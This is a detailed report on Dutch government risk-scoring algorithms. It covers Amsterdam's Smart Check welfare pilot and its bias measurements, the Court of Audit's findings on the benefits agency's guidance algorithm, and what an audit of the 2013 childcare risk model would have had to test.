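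The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to protect applicants from debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The benefits office had made much the same case for its childcare model.

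Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare applications and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Amsterdam had earlier used a tool called the Fraud Scorecard, which included gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood.

### How the model added up a score

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a method whose results people can take apart. Like Rotterdam's model, it learns from many small decision trees, but most of its trees look at only one input. The trees for each input combine into a table that gives a number of points for every possible value. The program adds up an applicant's points, starting from a fixed base value, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with this formula:

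score = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

Suppose the base value is −0.3. An earlier welfare application adds 0.4, the applicant's assets subtract 0.2, and having three registered addresses adds 0.5. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications scoring above 0.56, so this one would go to an investigator. With only one address, worth no points, the total would be −0.1 and the score 0.48. An official could therefore tell the applicant that she would not have been flagged without the extra addresses. Isolating the effect of one fact was much harder in Rotterdam's model, because each of its trees combined several questions.

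This kind of design makes a score explainable, but not necessarily fair. The table shows how many points an applicant gets for having three addresses, but not whether migrants are more likely to have three.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations that, as with the childcare model, officials had chosen to carry out. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn any prejudice in how staff had applied it.

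### The reviewers who approved and the council that objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out data protection and human rights impact assessments.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections:

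- The model then included year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

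The 3 per cent figure understates what the model might have found, because it covers only fraud and Smart Check was also meant to detect other serious mistakes. But the objection about proportionality does not depend on the exact figure, because the city intended to score every applicant to find a minority of faulty applications.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs in response to the council. They did not follow its advice to stop, which it had no power to enforce, and the council withdrew from the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the full council would ever have supported the plan and said there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said everyone had opposed it from the start.

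The elected city council had even less say beforehand. It first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The first test and four ways to measure bias

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the files it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the investigator saw no need to investigate further.

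People without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Their errors followed the opposite pattern, as they were more likely to wrongly select Dutch nationals and women. Overall, the model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

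These comparisons use the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrong flags among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
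| False positive rate: wrong flags among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off on the last because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken. About 60 per cent of the flagged Dutch files merited investigation, compared with 67 per cent of the flagged non-Dutch files.

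The results conflict because the two groups had different recorded error rates. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch files and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch files counted as worth investigating. In a simpler example, a model checks two groups of 100 applicants. It finds 80 per cent of the faulty files in each group and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
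|---|---|---|
| Files with a mistake | 50 | 20 |
| Faulty files flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Correct files flagged | 10 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The model seems fair in one respect, because an honest applicant has the same chance of a wrong flag in either group. But half the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. To reduce group B's share to a fifth while still finding the group's 16 faulty files, the model could wrongly flag only four people there. Honest applicants in group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

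The groups cannot be exactly equal on all four measures if their recorded error rates differ and the model flags anyone wrongly. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far when it describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of unnecessary investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because officials need to check only the applications the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to know which of the remaining applications were in order.

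Equal shares of wrongly flagged applicants can hide unequal treatment of honest applicants. If the city had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each nationality group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 35 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. All these measures also relied on recorded error rates that came from the judgments of the city's own staff.

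### Changing the weight of past cases

To reduce the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation.

Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, and officials had judged 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants to be worth investigating. A model trained on these cases will tend to give points to anything more common among non-Western applicants, even if it has no other connection with mistakes. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups a weighted total of about 50. For the applicants not judged worth investigating, the weights are swapped, so the 60 Western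 applicants count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, which again gives about 50 per group. An input that only separates the two groups then no longer helps the model predict whom officials judged worth investigating.

The developers needed to know people's nationality to set the weights, even though nationality was not an input. They also had to assume that the difference in the old cases should be corrected. If non-Western applicants really had made more mistakes, for instance because the forms were hard to follow, reweighting would discard some accurate information along with any prejudice.

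The method worked on the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, which became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the gap. The journalists discovered this later. A city spokesperson confirmed that Amsterdam's own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children, although parents had also been overrepresented among the high scores in Rotterdam.

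In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, was not persuaded. He wrote to officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could conceal discrimination against migrant women, and that correcting for that could still leave migrant women in particular postcodes worse off. Combinations of characteristics are hard to test because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare.

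### The live pilot

In the pilot, which ran from April to August 2023, the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or about 26 per cent, according to the city's final evaluation (cited in Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*). Çapkurt lectures in administrative law at Leiden and is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project.

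The application form told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, but nobody did. When the model flagged an application, an employee worked through a checklist of six questions. One was whether the three data points that contributed most to the score clearly indicated a problem. Others concerned supported housing, income and assets, and residence status. The employee either returned the application for normal processing or sent it to an enforcement specialist. The specialist investigated and advised a third colleague, who made the final decision. Unlike the officials who had reviewed childcare benefit files, these employees knew what had raised an applicant's score, and the city trained them not to rely too heavily on the score.

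Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports says that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly more likely than the old process to find applications that merited investigation. According to the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's documents, also reports that it selected applications more effectively than staff had.

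The disagreement is hard to settle because it is unclear whether the pilot had a proper comparison group. The joint investigation describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any comparison with caseworkers has to use applications from another period. Rotterdam's 2017 pilot was better designed in this respect because it included a blind comparison against a random group.

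On bias, there is more agreement about what the city saw. The differences by nationality and sex had both reversed.

| Stage | Nationality group more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men, little changed |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

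### Why the bias changed direction

Nobody has established the cause. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of flags was high partly because the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The developers had trained the model on cases of which more than half were worth investigating, but such cases were much rarer among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed the high number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the disadvantage moved from one group to another.

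The reweighting may have overcorrected. The developers had set the weights using old investigations and checked them on applications from 2021 and early 2022. If the people applying in mid-2023 had different incomes, housing or benefit histories, a correction that balanced results for the earlier group could easily have gone too far. This explanation fits the reversal by nationality better than the reversal by sex, because the developers had not tried to correct for sex. Still, as the effect on parents shows, changing the weights for one trait can shift the results for others.

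The difference could also have been due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and the applicants were evenly divided between men and women, a 22 per cent difference would mean roughly 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated both sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Under these assumptions, the pilot was too small to distinguish a real reversal from chance, and a comparison of smaller groups, such as migrant women, would have been even less reliable.

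The officials who judged the flags could also have influenced the result. A flag counted as wrong only when an official decided the file needed no investigation. If officials more readily confirmed suspicions about foreign applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and Dutch applicants would seem to be treated unfairly. The same effect could explain part of the pattern among caseworkers. The city could have tested for this by having a second official judge a sample of files with names and nationality removed.

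### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. The project team wanted to continue testing, for about another 12 months according to de Koning. De Koning conceded that the team could not definitely say the model was free of discrimination. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024.

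Groot Wassink dropped Smart Check because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the city should instead ask how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise its harmful forms. A month before the project ended, the local audit office had advised the executive to discuss with the council how certain it should be that an algorithm was free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive promised proposals for the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink therefore had no agreed limit to apply to the pilot's results. With one, the city might have continued the project or had clearer grounds for stopping it.

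### Three readings of the outcome

Smart Check can be seen as a success for auditing. The city looked for bias, found it and abandoned the model after a few months. It had spent an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on Deloitte. The benefits office, by contrast, ran its childcare model for more than six years. Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to defend continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias.

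But the pilot also exposed people to the model before the city knew whether it was fair. The 2022 re-examination had no consequences for applicants, whereas a flag in 2023 could lead to an investigation. The city could have reduced that risk by scoring new applications in the background while caseworkers continued to choose which to investigate, then having investigators examine a sample of the applications selected by each. This would have shown how the model handled current applicants, but not how staff behaved once they saw its advice. Testing staff behavior requires live use, ideally on a small scale and after the background test.

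De Zwart and many of the welfare recipients' advocates conclude instead that the city should not have tried to score applicants at all. De Zwart accepts that Amsterdam used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but still considers the project a bad idea. In his view, past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what a particular person will do. He has suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

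The pilot tested one model, with a badly set threshold and one attempt at correction, on fewer than 1,600 applications. That is too little to prove that a fair model is impossible, but it does support a narrower version of the objection. Amsterdam had to choose between measures of fairness and between groups to protect, and more data would not have removed the need to choose. IJmker argues that questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified are political, and that people cannot settle them with a checklist.

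Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is troubled that the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The executive had agreed with the audit office in October 2023 that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

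The comparison does not show that keeping Smart Check would have been better. In the pilot, the model seemed to disadvantage the same groups as the caseworkers, and it led to more investigations. But the city had recorded whom its caseworkers selected and which selections turned out to be unnecessary, so it could have held the caseworkers to the same standard as the model. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

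## The benefits office's algorithm since 2022 and the Court of Audit's findings

Amsterdam gave up scoring applicants, but the benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, still selects parents by algorithm. It now does so to offer help to those who are likely to have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. Since 2022 it has found most of these parents with an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance").

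Most of what is public about the algorithm comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's (Algemene Rekenkamer) *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025). The Court of Audit examines the central government's spending and operations and reports to parliament.

### From a prediction to a list

The agency started with a model that predicted who was most likely to get into payment difficulties. It introduced this "problematic reclaims" model in 2020, the year it permanently shut down the risk-classification model. This appears to be the model in which PwC found reused parts of the old one. The agency soon suspended it because it lacked privacy safeguards, and restarted it in 2021 after working on them.

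An evaluation then found that the model took too little account of what parents could afford. Some parents who were offered help replied that they could easily pay the coming reclaim. In 2022 the agency switched to a short database query that ranks parents by their number of open childcare benefit reclaims and takes their ability to pay into account. The query does not learn from past cases and, according to the Court, does not predict anything.

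The Court does not give the formula that combines the two inputs, but a hypothetical case shows why both matter. One household has four open reclaims and an income of €90,000, and another has three and an income of €24,000. Ranking by reclaims alone puts the first household higher, although the second probably needs help more. An official could explain a ranking based on both inputs to a parent in a few sentences, which nobody could do with the old model's dozens of interacting indicators.

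The simple query is better suited to interrupting a series of debts than to preventing the first one, because a parent who is being overpaid for the first time has no open reclaims yet. The agency wants to develop a new predictive algorithm, which might reach such parents earlier but would also bring back the questions about training data and proxy variables that the query largely avoids.

### What the guidance has achieved

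Colleagues, such as tax helpline staff, and outside organisations, such as childcare centres and neighbourhood teams, can also bring parents to the agency's attention. Guidance staff estimate that the algorithm accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of their contacts with parents.

A guide explains how the benefit works, why the parent has to repay money and how to avoid having to do so again. The guide can work with the parent to correct errors in the application, help her ask for a personal repayment plan, or refer her elsewhere for support. In some cases the parent can postpone repayment.

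From 2022 the agency approached 7,885 parents, and 1,841 of them had completed the guidance by June 2024. The Court counted completed cases, so more parents may have accepted help than the 1,841 given in press reports.

Guides had made 1,086 changes to applications by then. Of the changes that affected the amount to be repaid, 536 lowered it and 296, more than a third, raised it. The finance minister explained to the Tweede Kamer that conversations can bring up new facts that affect a benefit. Repaying more may still be better than letting an error continue for another year, but parents need to know that the amount could rise before they agree to talk.

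The Court concluded that the algorithm added great value because it helped the agency reach parents it would otherwise have missed. The Court's figures do not show whether those parents ended up with less debt. To find out, the agency could compare the debts of parents who ranked just high enough on the list to be called with those of similar parents who ranked just below them.

### What the Court tested

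The Court checked whether the agency had controlled 55 risks. It used a fixed framework with four themes: governance and accountability, data and model, privacy, and IT management. The framework covers, for example, whether an algorithm has a clear purpose, whether staff can explain its results, and who can alter it. The most serious gaps were in privacy and IT management.

| Requirement | What the Court found |
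|---|---|
| Current data protection impact assessment | Missing, in breach of the GDPR |
| No direct discrimination | The algorithm does not directly use discriminatory characteristics |
| Test for indirect discrimination and bias | Not done |
| Control over access | Limited view of the accounts that can reach the algorithm's environment |
| Secure links between systems | Missing; staff transfer parents' data by hand |
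| Control over changes | No formal process |
| Monitoring afterwards | Not sufficiently demonstrated |

IT controls help determine whether a test of the algorithm stays valid. If someone can change the query without a formal procedure or a reliable record, an auditor who approved it in January cannot be sure that the agency is running the same query in June. The data protection regulator had faced a similar problem with the old model because of gaps in its records.

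The missing impact assessment is harder to excuse because the agency had already stopped both the risk-classification model and the first guidance model over privacy failings. By 2025 it was again running an algorithm without a current assessment, using data about parents with debts and little money.

Because the agency selects parents to offer them help, a group may suffer if the agency selects it too rarely, whereas in the student-grant checks a group suffered if DUO selected it too often. The Court warned that some groups could have a smaller or greater chance of getting help. A test for indirect discrimination would therefore have to compare the parents selected with those who need help, not with all recipients. Statistics Netherlands could count both groups by origin at the agency's request, as it did for DUO. Frequent selection could also harm a group if what parents tell their guides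 can be used against them.

### From help to enforcement

The guides work in supervision teams, and many also regularly do other work, including checking benefits. They store their conversation notes and any changes to an application in the agency's general payment system. Colleagues who handle supervision, objections, complaints or fraud can read these records and use evidence from them.

The Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit) could not rule out that information from the guidance given to parents would lead to a supervision or fraud investigation. For example, suppose a guide calls a mother with two open reclaims. She says her child now attends childcare for 90 hours a month, not the 120 on her application, but she does not want to change the application yet. The guide records her refusal, and the agency sends her a letter warning that her benefit is wrong. A colleague who works on fraud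 can see all this without having spoken to her.

The Court of Audit did not establish whether the risks had materialised. When members of parliament asked about this in June 2025, the Court replied, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that it had examined only how well the agency controlled the risks. It referred the question to the state secretary.

The agency cannot keep the guidance completely separate from its other work, because once an official knows that the childcare hours are wrong, continuing to pay on the old figure would only add to the parent's debt. But the agency could pass on the corrected hours and withhold the rest of the conversation from fraud staff. It could also assign guides who do no supervision work. Either measure would let a guide tell parents more precisely who will learn what they say.

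The risk also undermines a common argument for judging algorithms more leniently when they are meant to help people. The commission on Rotterdam's welfare model distinguished between selecting people for help and selecting them for investigation, but that distinction holds only if the information stays with the people who help. An audit therefore has to follow the data after selection and check the access rights of everyone who can open the file, because reading the query would not reveal this problem.

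### The same gaps elsewhere in government

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has used its framework on other algorithms. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it tested nine algorithms that government bodies were using, of which three met all its basic requirements. It also recommended that ministries pay explicit attention to algorithms when they supervise arm's-length public bodies.

In October 2024 the Court published a broader survey of AI, in which seventy central government organisations reported 433 AI systems, including experiments. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had listed only about 5 per cent in the public Algorithm Register. The survey shows how widespread the gaps are, but it relies on self-reporting, and the Court did not test each system. A survey limited to AI could also miss a simple database query like Persoonlijk begeleiden, even though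 it determines which families get a call.

Detailed tests since then have found other weaknesses. The tax authority had a clear purpose for an algorithm that looks for carousel fraud, in which a company in a trading chain keeps the VAT it has charged. But the Court told the Tweede Kamer that the authority had no plan for monitoring whether the algorithm served that purpose and had not decided beforehand what performance would be good enough.

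The Court of Audit's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) covers an algorithm that Customs uses to pick shipments of strategic goods, such as those with military uses, for inspection. The Court checked 50 risks and found that Customs met none of the IT management requirements and could not explain whether its risk profiles were an effective way to choose what to inspect. The Court considered the privacy risks lower than for other selection algorithms because the profiles concern goods.

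These audits suggest that other government bodies share the benefits agency's weaknesses in documentation and IT control. They cannot give an overall failure rate for government algorithms, because the algorithms audited were not a random sample.

### Eighteen months after the audit

The Court gave Persoonlijk begeleiden a "point for attention", a milder verdict than a formal "shortcoming". It held the minister responsible for the failings, but took into account that the agency could not offer the guidance without the algorithm and had begun to improve its practices. It expected the minister to control the risks better during 2025.

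The agency acknowledged that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use. It had drawn up safeguards for its selection tools in 2023. In December 2024 it produced a vision document on algorithms, published by the Eerste Kamer, in which it promised to prevent past mistakes from recurring. But it had many algorithms to review, and Persoonlijk begeleiden was not a top priority, partly because it provided a service and partly because the agency planned a new predictive algorithm.

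In its 2026 report, the Algemene Rekenkamer noted that the agency had made a plan to improve its IT and meet the privacy requirements. The work was unfinished and would need attention for years.

On 5 December 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dienst Toeslagen was still using the algorithm and had not put it in the public register, so citizens could not check how it worked. The news agency ANP's summary of the article, published by Dagblad010 as *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), includes no reply from the agency, whose earlier explanation was that other algorithms had priority.

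The agency has been slow to register its algorithms. In 2024 it had published five of the 22 clusters of algorithms it considered to have a significant impact on people. By mid-2025 it had identified 26 clusters but still published only five. It attributed this to new developments and a staff shortage. Customs went from one published algorithm to all 48 over roughly the same period. The benefits agency planned to publish 11 clusters in 2025 and the rest in 2026. If Persoonlijk begeleiden is among them, the agency had less than a month left to publish it on schedule when de Volkskrant's article appeared.

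The agency has registered other algorithms meant to help people, so this algorithm's helpful purpose does not explain its absence from the Algorithm Register either. The register's *Overview of the status of those affected* covers an algorithm that identifies where victims of the scandal are getting stuck in the redress process, and its *UHT Attender* covers one that keeps these parents informed. Both entries list a data protection impact assessment. The register's *KOT scheme*, which covers the compensation scheme for parents, lists a human rights assessment as well.

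Government bodies may withhold an algorithm, or leave out risk indicators that people could manipulate, but they must be able to justify the exception, according to a letter from the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025). The risk of manipulation would be a weak justification here, because the Court has already published the two main inputs and parents are unlikely to run up debts to get a call from a guide.

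The Court can publish its findings and press the minister to act, but it cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm. An immediate stop might have done more harm than good here, since it would have cut off most of the contacts through which parents got help. The agency suspended the earlier model in 2020, which shows that a pause need not end a project, but milder measures were also available. A body with the power to impose conditions could have let the calls continue while requiring the agency to block fraud staff's access to the notes immediately and complete the impact assessment by a fixed date. It could then have suspended the algorithm if the agency failed to comply.

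## What an audit of the 2013 model would have had to test

The Court of Audit tested Persoonlijk begeleiden only after guides had started calling parents. The 2013 risk-classification model never had such a test, even after it was in use. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that the office should not have used the model in the form it did, but by then nobody could audit the original. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the study of the model's results sent with the ministry's letter, has no data for 2013. For 2014 it has only the number of reviews, because the office could no longer retrieve the indicator scores from its archive.

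An auditor in early 2013 would have had access to the software, the training files and the staff who chose them. The table lists ten tests for such an audit. The stopping points are proposals based on the later cases, not rules that applied at the time.

| Test | What an auditor could have examined in 2013 | Result that would stop deployment | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Letters to parliament, data protection law, equal treatment law | The office cannot say whether it is looking for mistakes or fraud, or why it needs the data | Childcare model, which had both aims |
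| Meaning of "incorrect application" | A few hundred corrected files and the reason for each correction | Many labels reflect missing papers, tiny shortfalls or the office's own mistakes | Rotterdam, where a forgotten housemate and a lie could get the same label |
| Choice of training files | The source of every example | Suspicion decided which files had a known outcome, and no random sample corrects for it | Smart Check, trained on cases staff had chosen to investigate |
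| Necessity of each input | The list of indicators and the other data the office held | A less intrusive input would do, or nobody can explain the link with errors | Citizenship indicator |
| Selection ratios | A trial run on the previous year's applications, counted by nationality | A large gap that real differences in errors do not explain | DUO's student-grant checks |
| Proxy variables | The same trial run, repeated without particular inputs | The gap remains without nationality, and the office cannot justify the inputs behind it | DUO, which had no nationality field |
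| Accuracy | Nothing yet; staff would have had to check a random sample | The model finds few more real errors than random selection | Rotterdam's 2017 pilot |
| What the reviewer sees | A trial with a few reviewers and draft letters | Reviewers cannot tell applicants what to clear up | Childcare model, compared with Smart Check's checklist |
| What follows from a flag | Reclaim rules, waiting times and debts from earlier checks | A small mistake can cost a year's benefit | Childcare model |
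| Retesting | The plan for updating the model | Staff can change the model without repeating the tests | Rotterdam, where about 30 per cent of the variables changed between versions |

An auditor could have found the citizenship indicator in an afternoon by reading the list of inputs. The office already held the residence data needed for the narrower indicator that the regulator later proposed. Most of the other tests would have taken weeks, and testing accuracy would have taken months.

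### The purpose and the meaning of "incorrect"

The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's study of what happened to selected applicants. An auditor would have had to determine first which of the two the model predicted, because a fraud investigation needs some evidence of intent, which the training files did not provide.

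In 2013, the Dutch data protection act already required a public body to show that it needed the data it used, and the constitution prohibited discrimination. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepts different treatment by nationality only for "very weighty reasons". Staff's impression that foreign applicants made more mistakes would not have met that standard. The office soon had reason to doubt that impression, because when it searched for Ghanaian applicants in 2014, it recorded in a written analysis that it had found no link between nationality and misuse.

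To test the label, an auditor could have drawn 200 "incorrect" applications and grouped them by what had gone wrong. The first group would be parents who had received too much money under a proportional rule. The other groups would be parents who had underpaid the childcare centre by a few euros, parents who had not sent a document, and parents whose documents the office had lost. If only the first group fit the model's stated purpose, the office would have had to relabel its examples before training the model.

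A child-welfare model in Latin America had a similar fault. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of it that the authors' organisation, Eticas, did in 2019 and 2020. They withhold the country's name for confidentiality. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, and each month it suggested alerts for the highest-scoring 5 per cent. It predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, but officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had chosen entry to the programme from five candidate targets because the model could predict it best.

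Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, so the model directed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases. The Dutch label had the same weakness, because it also trained the model to predict what officials had done.

### How uneven checking creates a false difference

Suppose 10,000 people applied for a benefit, 1,000 of them without Dutch nationality, and 10 per cent of each group made an error. Officials checked half of the non-Dutch applicants and a tenth of the Dutch ones, chosen at random within each group. The model's developers treat every unchecked application as correct.

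| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Applications with an error | 100 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Applications checked | 500 | 900 |
| Errors found | 50 | 90 |
| Recorded error rate, all applications | 5% | 1% |
| Recorded error rate, checked applications only | 10% | 10% |

In the developers' data, non-Dutch applicants seem five times as likely as Dutch applicants to make an error only because officials checked them more often.

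The developers now delete nationality but keep another trait that 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 20 per cent of Dutch applicants have, such as having moved recently. The trait is unrelated to errors, and within each nationality group, officials checked people with the trait as often as people without it.

| | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch applicants | 600 | 400 |
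| Dutch applicants | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Recorded errors, all applications | 48 of 2,400 (2.0%) | 92 of 7,600 (1.2%) |
| Recorded errors, checked applications only | 48 of 480 (10%) | 92 of 920 (10%) |
| Actual errors | 240 of 2,400 (10%) | 760 of 7,600 (10%) |

Of the 48 recorded errors among people with the trait, 30 come from the 600 non-Dutch applicants (5 per cent) and 18 from the 1,800 Dutch applicants (1 per cent). The trait appears to predict errors only because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants have it and officials checked that group more often. If the office selects everyone with the trait, it checks 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 20 per cent of Dutch applicants, a selection ratio of 3, although both groups make the same number of errors per person.

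If the developers train only on checked applications, both error rates return to 10 per cent and nationality no longer appears to predict errors. This works only if officials chose applications at random within each group. If they instead checked non-Dutch applicants at random but Dutch applicants only after a strong tip, they might find errors in 180 of the 900 Dutch files. The checked files would then show an error rate of 20 per cent for Dutch applicants and 10 per cent for the others, which is also a false difference.

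An auditor can calculate how wrong the recorded figures might be. In the first version of the example, the non-Dutch error rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all 500 unchecked applications were correct, to 55 per cent, if all of them were wrong. For Dutch applicants the range is 1 to 91 per cent. With ranges this wide, an agency would not yet have the evidence to rank anyone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a formal version of this approach, which judges an algorithm against every pattern of missing outcomes that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

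The benefits office may have avoided the most basic mistake, because staff had reviewed most of its first training examples by hand. An auditor would still have had to check whether the correct and incorrect files came from the same sources. If most of the incorrect files came from a list of suspects, such as the fraud register's forerunner, and most of the correct ones came from routine checks, the model could have learned to recognise whatever had put people on the list.

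More data of the same kind would not have solved this. Revelas, Boldea and Werker argue in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) that insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud may never arrive at the right estimates, however many claims they investigate. They propose choosing claims partly at random.

Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects and take up reviewers' time, but the office had enough staff to do them. Between 2014 and 2019 its staff reviewed about 26,000 childcare applications that the model had selected, or roughly 4,400 a year. At that rate, they could have reviewed a random sample of 1,000 non-Dutch and 1,000 Dutch applicants in about five months. If both groups had true error rates near 10 per cent, the office could have measured the difference between them to within about 2.6 percentage points.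 It could have checked these files without reclaiming anything, as Amsterdam did with its first test.

### Three tests for proxy variables

An auditor would have had to test more than the citizenship indicator, because a large nationality disparity remained after the office removed it. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 21 per cent of the childcare applicants whom staff reviewed after selection by the model lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4 per cent of all recipients. These shares imply that people without Dutch nationality were about 6 times as likely to be selected as Dutch nationals. In one month of 2019, after the removal, they made up 21.2 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores and 4.5 per cent of everyone else, which implies a ratio of about 5.7.

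The comparison is rough because the first figure covers people whom staff reviewed over several years and the second covers high scores in one month. The indicator had also lost its predictive value by the time the office removed it, so removing it in 2013 might have had a larger effect. Even so, a ratio of 5.7 without any nationality input would have needed an explanation.

One likely contributor was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that Dutch authorities use. According to the office's impact assessment, this input was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was 2 years in the selected group and 28 years among all childcare benefit recipients. The Ministry of Finance acknowledged the link with nationality and told the data protection regulator about it in April 2022, almost two years after the regulator's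 report on the model.

The median of 2 years is suspicious. At least half of the selected group had a number no more than two years old, but only 21 per cent lacked Dutch nationality. If the figures cover the same people, at least 29 per cent of the group were Dutch nationals with numbers that new, and it is hard to see why there would be so many. A data fault could explain it, for instance if the system stored missing dates as zero. An auditor would have had to rule that out before discussing fairness.

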